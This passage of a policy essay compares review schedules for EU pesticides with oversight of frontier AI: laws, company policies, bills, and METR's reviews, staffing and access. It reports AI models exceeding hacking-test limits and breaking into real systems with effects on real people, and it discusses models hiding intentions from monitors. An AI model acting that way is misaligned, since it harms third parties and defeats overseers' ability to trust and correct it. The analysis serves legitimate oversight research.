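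The table estimates the review load from the EU's roughly 450 active substances, a tenth of which are candidates for substitution on a seven-year cycle. For simplicity, it treats the rest as ordinary substances that the EU has already renewed once, although the low-risk ones would drop out of the schedule under the Council's plan. The wait is the average time from a random moment to the next scheduled review, assuming reviews happen on time.

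| Design | Scheduled reviews a year | Average wait for an ordinary substance |
|---|---|---|
| Present rules, 15 years | 33 | 7½ years |
| Council's position, 25 years | 23 | 12½ years |
| Council's position plus four random reviews a year | 27 | 11½ years |
| Commission's proposal | 6 | No scheduled review |

The estimate from EFSA's director implies that reviewers finish about 25 renewals a year. The Council's tiers would bring the scheduled load just below that, leaving little capacity for the existing backlog or for triggered reviews.

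The weakest part of any tier system is sorting substances into tiers. Since 34 of the substances that failed renewal were not candidates for substitution, many future problems will probably be in the tier with the longest interval. PAN Europe objected in *EU Member States back weakening of pesticide safety* (2026) that longer approvals would keep hazardous pesticides in use. Tiers can also move work to another office. For biocides, the Council would review active substances every 15 or 25 years but keep national product reviews at every ten. The Dutch ministry expected that each national authority would then have to consider new evidence on the substances as well as the products, repeating work that the EU now does once.

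Random selection would help the authority find out what the sorting has missed. Each year, it would choose a few substances at random from the long-interval tier and review them fully. The US tax authority audits a random sample of returns for a similar reason, to estimate how much tax evasion its targeted audits miss.

Four random reviews a year would find few problems, but they would give the EU evidence it now lacks about how many ordinary substances would fail a review. After seven and a half years, reviewers would have 30 results. If none of the 30 substances failed, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 10% of the tier would fail. If three failed, the best estimate would be that about 40 of the 405 ordinary substances would fail, and the EU would have good reason to shorten the interval. The same method would work for security clearances, with investigators fully reinvestigating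 a random sample of people who had passed the automated checks.

Companies would probably object to the cost, because a manufacturer whose substance was drawn would have to pay for a full dossier on a product nobody suspected, while its competitors paid nothing. A yearly fee on all approved substances could cover the dossiers. The manufacturer would also need time to produce new studies, so the authority would have to draw the substances several years before the reviews began.

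## What frontier AI rules and proposals put on a schedule

In most scheduled reviews of frontier models, the developer has its own staff reassess its model or safety procedures and sends the result to a public authority. The small pool of independent evaluators and government testers comes under strain only when a rule also requires an outside review, and few rules require one on fixed dates.

No rule in force in the EU, California or New York grants frontier models an approval that expires. One bill before the US Congress would require a one-time approval before release.

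### The European code

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes how to do this. Signing is voluntary, and developers may show in other ways that they comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission's powers to demand information, get access to models and order recalls began on 2 August 2026.

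A signatory must assess its safety framework, the document that sets out how it manages risk, at least every 12 months after putting a model on the market. It must judge whether its procedures suit the models it expects to build and sell over the next year, list any occasions when it did not follow them, and explain why.

A signatory must also update its report on each of its most capable models at least every six months. The report explains why the company considers the model's risks acceptable. An update rests on a full risk assessment, though the company may reuse the parts of the last one that still hold. The company sends it to the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, within five business days of approving it. It can skip the six-month update in three cases:

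- The model's abilities and behaviour have not changed since the last report.
- The company will release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model counts as similarly safe or safer than a reference model on every risk the company has identified.

If a company releases its best model on 1 January, an update is due by 1 July. The company can skip the update if it plans to launch a stronger model on 20 July, although the new model needs its own report. A company that replaces its best model about every six months may therefore never write a scheduled update. The requirement mainly affects companies that keep improving a model without replacing it.

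Much of the remaining work comes from reviews triggered by events. Each report must state the conditions under which its safety argument would fail, and the company must update the report if one of them occurs or if, for instance, a serious incident involving a similar model undermines the argument. If the company changes the model enough to require an update, it must finish updating the report before customers get the new version. After a serious incident, it must report to the AI Office at least every four weeks until the matter is resolved.

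### Outside evaluators under the code

Under the code, independent evaluators test the model as part of the company's risk assessment and study it after its release. Because the six-month update rests on such an assessment, the company may need evaluators again for each update. For the studies after release, the company must give a suitable number of evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. It may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases.

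The code lets a company go ahead without outside testers if it searched early and could not find qualified ones, provided that it allows for the extra uncertainty and explains the gap in its report. A medical device company that could not find a notified body had no such exemption until the EU changed the law. The exemption avoids a similar queue, but some models may reach the market without any outside test.

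If the AI Office does not read a report, the model stays on sale, just as an EU law stays in force when the report required by its review clause goes unread. The code makes reports easier to check by requiring at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the Office can ask for more. But the code does not require the Office to respond to a report by a set date.

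The AI Act includes approvals that expire, though not for frontier models. Notified bodies certify some "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that identify people by their faces. The certificates last at most four years for the uses listed in the Act and five for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Extending a certificate requires a reassessment. If a company built a high-risk system on a frontier model, the certificate would cover the system, not the model.

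### State laws in America

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It places its heaviest duties on those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, which must publish a safety framework and review it at least once a year. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models inside the company. These summaries are due every three months unless the developer chooses another reasonable schedule and notifies the office in writing.

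SB 53 requires developers to disclose how far they used third-party evaluators, but does not require them to use any. A company that skips its yearly review can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million, but its models stay in use. Starting in 2027, California's Department of Technology must also recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions, including the one that determines which models the law covers.

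New York's RAISE Act, which lawmakers amended to follow California's law closely, also requires a yearly framework review. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has also passed a law on frontier AI, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three states' laws under transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. AEI, a free-market think tank, defends this approach, arguing that the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. The same reasoning counts against long review intervals, because a framework reviewed in January may not fit the model the company releases in October.

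A company subject to both state laws and the European code could have to complete three yearly framework reviews, though one document might serve for all of them. With four summaries for California and two updates to an EU report, a developer with one leading model would have at most nine scheduled items a year, a modest load for a company with thousands of employees. The offices that receive the documents would have to find people able to judge them, and EU lawmakers' response to the Commission's reports suggests that many of them could go unanswered.

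### What companies have promised

Anthropic has made the most definite commitment. Version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, calls for a public risk report every three to six months, with outside review only in some circumstances. Because a company can rewrite its own policy, missing a report has little legal consequence unless a law such as SB 53 makes the policy enforceable.

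OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 ties assessments to events, such as a new frontier model or a significant change in how people can use one. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to run evaluations each time a model's "effective compute" grew sixfold and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning, the further training that follows the main run. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms.

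An interval tied to growth in effective compute shortens when development speeds up. If effective compute grew fourfold a year, a sixfold increase would take about 15 months. If it grew tenfold a year, it would take about nine. Evaluators would then have more reviews to do and less warning before each one. A calendar schedule keeps the number of reviews steady, but each review has to cover more change when development is faster.

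In September 2026 SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary accord with the White House. It originally had no dates, but the companies have since accepted deadlines (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Each company is to set up an internal safety monitoring team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for its safety controls in place, and it aims to convene an independent board committee to review compliance.

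These dates are for single steps, and the accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. An auditor could begin a yearly cycle or write one report and leave. Six large companies looking for auditors in the same month is similar to the pesticide approvals all falling due together, but here a company only has to sign a contract to meet the deadline.

### Proposals in Congress

Licensing was an early idea for regulating frontier AI. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recounts that OpenAI once openly supported licences for powerful models. In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing system run by an independent body. Lawmakers then moved towards requiring companies to publish safety frameworks, but the idea of requiring approval before release has now returned.

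*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three current proposals. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff announced on 3 December, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent verification organisations would do the checking. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Of the three proposals they compare, they describe only this one as a licensing regime, and they mention no date in the comparison on which an approval would lapse.

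The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before any deployment, including internal use. Models would have to meet federal safety standards. The evaluators could follow a model through its development without waiting for the company to send a file, and reviews would not need a fixed interval. They would be government staff, which makes hiring the main constraint. Most of the draft's measures would start 18 months after it became law, so if it were signed in June 2027, they would start in December 2028.

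Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act relies on independent verification organisations, as MONITOR does, but sets no binding federal safety standards. Its history shows how a review interval can become less definite. An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would have required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). That is eight audits a year, compared with EPA's 48 pesticide cases, although auditing a whole AI company may be far more work. The summary of the July bill lists independent audits and "ongoing assessments" for the larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

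In June 2026 Anthropic also proposed a framework that called for mandatory independent testing and a government power to delay or block deployment. According to Quartz (2026), it would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending. In October Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that the company had shown to lawmakers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would "periodically" evaluate each lab and its frontier models. The labs could pay the evaluators, as long as payment did not depend on the results. This resembles the arrangement for notified bodies, whose customers also choose and pay them.

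An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the draft would have 72 hours after finishing the evaluation to report it. The government could then block the model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. Regular evaluations would have little effect under this rule if most of the risks evaluators found fell below the threshold for blocking a model.

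Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in November 2026 in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2". He called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs and government power to block risky training. He also suggested that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Each such model would trigger the wait, whatever the date. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported that his proposals had met a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

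### The inventory

The proposals in the table are not law.

| Rule or proposal | What it covers | How often | Who reviews | If nobody does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Safety framework | Every 12 months | Developer | Models stay on sale |
| EU code | Risk reports on the most capable models | Every 6 months, with exemptions | Developer, normally with outside evaluators | Models stay on sale |
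| EU AI Act certificates | Some high-risk systems, not frontier models | Every 4 or 5 years | Notified body | Certificate expires |
| California SB 53 | Safety framework | Yearly | Developer | Possible fine; models stay in use |
| California SB 53 | Risks from internal use | Every 3 months, or as the developer sets | Developer | Possible fine; models stay in use |
| New York RAISE Act | Safety framework | Yearly, from 2027 | Developer | Possible fine; models stay in use |
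| Anthropic's policy | Company risk report | Every 3 to 6 months | Anthropic, sometimes with outsiders | No automatic effect |
| White House accord | Model safety | No interval | Outside auditor | No automatic effect |
| MONITOR Act (proposed) | Each advanced model | Once, before release | Independent verifiers | No release without approval |
| SAFE AI Act (proposed) | Each frontier model | Before internal or external use | Government evaluators | Government can block |
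| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Larger developers and their models | "Ongoing" in the July summary | Independent verifiers | Government can block |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Labs and frontier models | "Periodically" | Registered evaluators | Government can block only for severe, imminent risk |

### Approval once, or approval that runs out

A renewal date affects a frontier model only if it arrives before the developer withdraws the model. Pesticides stay on sale for decades, but AI companies often replace a model within a year or two. A four-year licence would usually outlast the model it covered and never come up for renewal, while a six-month licence would come up for renewal with the model still in use.

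Renewal would also add a lot of work for outside evaluators. Suppose five developers each release three frontier models a year and keep four on sale (invented figures). Approval before release would require 15 reviews a year. If each approval lasted only six months, the 20 models on sale would also need 40 renewals a year, nearly three times the number of initial reviews. Some renewals would be quick, because the evaluators had tested the model six months earlier and little had changed. Others could take as long as a first review, if users had found new ways around the safeguards.

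Lawmakers who want regular outside checks could schedule audits of each company and have events trigger reviews of individual models. An auditor who visits each lab twice a year can look at all its models, its security and whether it follows its own framework. The abandoned draft with twice-yearly audits worked roughly this way. But the auditor would have less time for any one model, and Colorado's reviewers found that an item covering a whole utilities commission was too large to review thoroughly.

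The default when a review is late matters even for a single approval before release. If a model cannot go on sale until a tester has finished, a slow tester costs the developer revenue, and the developer will press for a deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a June 2026 blueprint for federal rules that would let developers release a model if the federal evaluator, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, missed its deadline. The institute pointed out that the requirement would have no real force until the centre had enough staff and tools to keep pace with every frontier release.

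## Could evaluators of frontier AI keep to a schedule?

The rules and proposals on frontier AI cover only a handful of companies, so outside reviewers would have far fewer cases than EPA, which has 726 for pesticides. A few dozen full-time reviewers could examine each company thoroughly once a year and check its new models as well, but they could not repeat the full examination every three months. Published reviews also suggest that reviewers depend on what a company lets them see at least as much as on how many reviewers there are.

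### Staff time per review

METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests frontier models, has published enough about its work for a rough calculation. Its smallest jobs took a few staff-weeks. According to METR, one employee spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the systems that monitor AI agents inside Anthropic. In a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, METR and the research group Redwood Research each supplied one person, for a total of six staff-weeks.

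METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research took much longer. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, or roughly 28 staff-weeks. METR held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

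A full review of a company would cover more. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report deals with four kinds of danger, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). If each needed 28 staff-weeks, a full review would take 112, though this is only a guess. Reviewers who return to a company they know should work faster, but METR still called its answer to that one question highly uncertain.

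Few organisations can do this work, and their work overlaps. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, and METR both assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the summer of 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models for their governments. METR also works with AISI and gives technical help to the EU's AI Office. It is uncertain how many people these bodies could assign to a fixed schedule, so it is easier to work out how many a schedule would need.

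METR published at least 11 assessments of particular companies or models in 2026, five of them between 22 September and 5 November. Seven dealt only with Anthropic and three with OpenAI or its models. Google and Meta appeared only in a joint report on four companies. Without a schedule, outside reviewers have mostly assessed companies that invited them.

### Where the load passes capacity

The table shows how many full-time reviewers it would take to cover the six companies that signed the White House accord, assuming each reviewer has 40 weeks a year for reviews.

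| Effort per review | Once a year | Every six months | Every three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 staff-weeks (a test of one safeguard) | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 28 staff-weeks (one question in depth) | 4 | 8 | 17 |
| 112 staff-weeks (four questions in depth) | 17 | 34 | 67 |

Twelve reviewers could study one question at each company every six months, but they could not fully review each company even once a year. Thirty-six reviewers, or six per company, could do full reviews every six months with almost no time to spare. Full reviews every three months would require about twice as many reviewers.

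The real limit is tighter because reviewers specialize. A biologist who can judge whether a model would help someone make a pathogen cannot take over a study of software agents when that team falls behind. The 36 reviewers would therefore work more like several small offices than one large one, and small offices need more spare capacity to avoid long waits.

The calculation also leaves out the work of keeping tests up to date, which hardly exists for pesticides. METR rates models by how long the tasks they can complete take people. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that this length had been doubling every four months for the best models. At that rate, task length grows almost threefold between six-monthly reviews and eightfold in a year, so a test that is hard at one review may be useless at the next. *AI R&D-relevant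 model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that capabilities are "getting harder to measure". Eleven METR staff contributed to that work, and two of them had also reviewed Anthropic's report a month earlier, so some of the same people have to build the tests and carry out the reviews.

### METR's review of Anthropic's August report

Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published on 14 August 2026, covers the company's models up to 15 July. More than 65 of its 186 pages are about misalignment, the danger that models act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic raised its estimate of this risk from very low to low.

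METR reviewed that part on 20 October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) described their work as "relatively lightweight" in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to block the review or redact parts of it, but did neither.

The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. They were also not confident that their methods would have detected a higher risk.

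If reviewers would give the same answer whether the risk was low or moderate, they could keep to any schedule for years without telling anyone much about the risk. Their reviews would be close to perfunctory, however carefully they read the document.

METR's review appeared 67 days after Anthropic's report and 97 days after the last date the report covered. Anthropic had issued its previous Risk Report on 24 February, 171 days before this one. If the next report followed after the same interval, the review would have taken up about two-fifths of it. Anthropic's policy allows three to six months between reports. At three months, the next would have been due on 14 November, leaving 25 days to act on the review. In September, between the report and the review, METR also evaluated a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5.

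METR's earlier reviews also took weeks or months. METR (2026) worked from a report on sabotage dated 11 February, received a revised version on 3 March and published its review on 12 March, 29 days after the first version. Its review of part of the February Risk Report came out after 73 days. These are calendar days, and nobody outside METR can tell how many of them its staff spent on the reviews.

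In the February case, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey to argue that its models could not automate research, and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because later evidence, including its own tests, showed that the model could not do such research. The delay helped here, because that evidence did not exist when Anthropic published the report.

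METR had far more access when it reviewed the August report's section on automated research, because it was carrying out the 28-staff-week study at the same time. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

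The public report stated that AI was making Anthropic's research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, with a central estimate just under two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. A reviewer with only the public document could not have known how close the decision was, even with unlimited time.

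### Reviewers inside the companies

To address the problem of access, Anthropic has begun giving a METR team access like an employee's, as it announced on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The team's six members have desks, company equipment and use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto what they publish but can require certain redactions. SecureBio, which works on biological threats, and the consultancy Accenture also evaluate Anthropic, with less access and narrower rights to publish.

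OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and decides what to publish, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. METR now has staff or agreements at both companies, so these arrangements have increased the number of evaluator placements faster than the number of organisations filling them.

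Reviewers inside a company can see training and monitoring as they happen, so they can spread their work over the year instead of starting afresh with a long finished report. METR argues in its *Progress Report* (2026) that periodically assessing a whole company is much more promising than assessing a single model at release, since companies use their strongest models internally first. METR tried this in its joint report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). It assessed the month to 16 March and published the results on 19 May, 64 days later. One round a year at that speed looks manageable.

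Critics doubt that access makes METR a real check. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no, arguing that METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic, and that the company could withdraw any authority METR has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some lab staff. It also disclosed that one member of its team studying Anthropic's research had declined a job offer from the company, and it had a colleague without the conflict check that person's work.

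The same study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Part-way through, Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and other work. METR reported both facts, along with its concern that criticising redactions could affect future access. METR's staff could see more than any earlier reviewers had, but because Anthropic controlled publication, the public had to take more on trust.

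More money or staff would not have restored the cancelled check. Gyges's complaint about authority therefore matters more than the one about staff numbers, which has a known remedy. A law could give reviewers a right to the data, just as EPA can order studies from manufacturers.

### Delay, haste and the unfinished review

Pesticide manufacturers may need years to produce a missing study, but AI companies already have most of the information reviewers need, so reviewers wait for the companies to decide to release it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) records that Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions during one review and supplied passages that it had cut from the public version. A schedule could allow a few weeks for this, but a company that doesn't want to answer could delay for as long as it likes unless the law gives the reviewer some recourse.

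Rushed testing would probably make models look safer than they are. Testers measure what a model can do by trying different instructions and tools until its results stop improving. If they stop early, they report a lower ability than the model has. METR had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3 and said it expected that more effort would have produced higher scores, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. Like patent examiners, testers who run short of time tend to find nothing wrong, and a company can then call the risk low.

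The default today is to postpone reviews of existing models, as it is with pesticides at EPA. Nothing happens to a model already on sale if METR reviews it late, whereas a new release has a launch date and a developer waiting for results.

Incidents also take up time that a schedule assumes is free, and investigating one can be a large job. On 4 August 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond the limits of a hacking test in nine of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed on 23 October, 80 days later, which was longer than METR had taken over the misalignment section.

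Not every incident triggers a review. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four earlier cases in which the company's models broke into real systems during tests. Anthropic found one of them, from January, only in August, while collecting records that METR, an outside reviewer, had requested. A system that relied on incident reports would have missed this case for seven months, and perhaps permanently.

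### Can AI tools relieve the reviewers?

The four incidents are also the best evidence both for and against automated review. After finding the fourth, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, the written records of what its models had done. A first scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, which Anthropic's model Claude then reviewed. Claude found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. At one minute each, reviewing the 9.2 million by hand would have taken about 100 people a full year.

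But the August discovery happened because an earlier automated search had failed. In July, an AI agent searched for tests in which Claude might have had internet access, and Anthropic scanned the roughly 141,000 transcripts it found. The agent overlooked a set of tests that included the January incident. The scan may have worked well, but it did not cover those transcripts.

Checking the machine's work by hand is hard because a random sample can miss rare problems. If reviewers drew 3,000 transcripts at random from the 472 million that the first scan had set aside and found nothing wrong, they could be 95% confident that fewer than one in a thousand had a problem. That could still leave almost 472,000 bad transcripts. Random checks work for pesticides because reviewers want to know whether a tenth of the substances would fail, whereas reviewers of AI may be looking for a single bad transcript.

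AI has done worse at the parts of a review that need judgement. Reviewers constantly have to invent new tests, but when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its researchers found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments, and much of a risk report is argument. The Risk Report includes a two-page section headed "Claude's review of this risk assessment". However good that review is, a model that had learned to hide its intentions would be a poor judge of whether it had hidden intentions.

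Those results date from November 2026 and may not last, given how fast models improve. If AI took over half the work in a full review, six companies could each have one every three months with 34 reviewers instead of 67, which a team of six at each company could just manage. People would probably keep doing the interviews, negotiations over access and final judgement for longer, which limits how short a review can be.

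AI also gives reviewers more to cover. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a multiple as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI. If reviewers become twice as productive while the models change twice as fast between reviews, they will be no better able to keep up.

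### Designs for a renewable licence

The licence designs below are hypothetical. Suppose each of the six companies releases three frontier models a year and sells each for 18 months. A first review of a model takes 28 staff-weeks and a full review of a company takes 112. A light renewal, which checks only what has changed, takes six staff-weeks.

| Design | Reviews a year | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|
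| Licence for each model, full renewal every six months | 54 | 38 |
| Licence for each model, light renewal every six months | 54 | 18 |
| One approval before release, no renewal | 18 | 13 |
| Licence for the company, renewed every six months | 12 | 34 |
| Licence for the company, renewed yearly | 6 | 17 |
| Yearly company licence plus approval of each new model | 24 | 29 |

Only the first design needs more than the 36 reviewers that six per company would provide, and it spends most of their time on the wrong models. If a company releases a model every four months, each one is no longer its newest by the first renewal at six months. Older models still need some attention, but a light renewal could cover that. A company licence avoids the problem because it isn't tied to a single model.

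A yearly company licence with approval of each new model is the best use of a limited staff. Each company would need 112 staff-weeks a year for its renewal and 84 for its three releases, or 196 in all. A team of six has 240, which leaves 44 for incidents. Renewing every six months would raise the total to 308, which is 68 more than the team has. With yearly renewal, though, models could handle tasks eight times as long by the next full review if the recent pace continued. The approval of each release would have to catch the dangers that appear in between.

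For that reason, the events that trigger an extra review matter more than the interval. The European code's list of such events is a good start, but it should also include a large gain in the ability of a company's internal models, since a new model may do its riskiest work before it goes on sale. The company should not be the only one to decide whether such an event has happened. Reviewers working inside the company could open a review themselves, which would partly address the objection to the EU's pesticide proposal, under which the Commission would decide when to open one.

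Tiers could save more time, though the pesticide record shows how easily a regulator can sort things wrongly. A safer rule would set a company's tier by its most capable model, whether or not that model is on sale, and move the company up at once when a new model does better on the agreed tests. The tests would have to get harder as models improve, because the tiers no longer separate companies once most of them score near the top.

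The rule for what happens when a review runs late needs the most care, because AI models have short lives. The Commission's latest pesticide extensions averaged 29 months, longer than the 18-month life assumed here for a model. An automatic extension of even one year could amount to permanent permission. But if every licence ended on its date, a company would have to stop selling even when the review was late because reviewers had fallen ill. The EU's rescue of medical device certificates suggests a middle course. A company would get a few more weeks for reviewers to finish only if it had handed over everything on time and had not refused a check or held back data. This rule would have given a company in Anthropic's position a reason to go ahead with the check on computing power.

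An approval's expiry also does less when a company has published the model for anyone to download, because others can keep running it. For those models, only the approval decision before release can stop a danger from spreading.

Paying for the reviewers would be comparatively easy. If each cost $500,000 a year, including computing and overheads, 36 would cost $18 million, or $3 million per company. That is 0.6% of the $500 million in revenue at which California's heaviest duties begin. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its study, only free use of the company's models. It relies on donors, who committed about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. A public body that collected fees from the companies and assigned the reviewers would avoid the weakness of the notified bodies, whose customers choose them. Lawmakers would also have to let it spend all the fees it collected, which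 Congress did not let EPA do for years.
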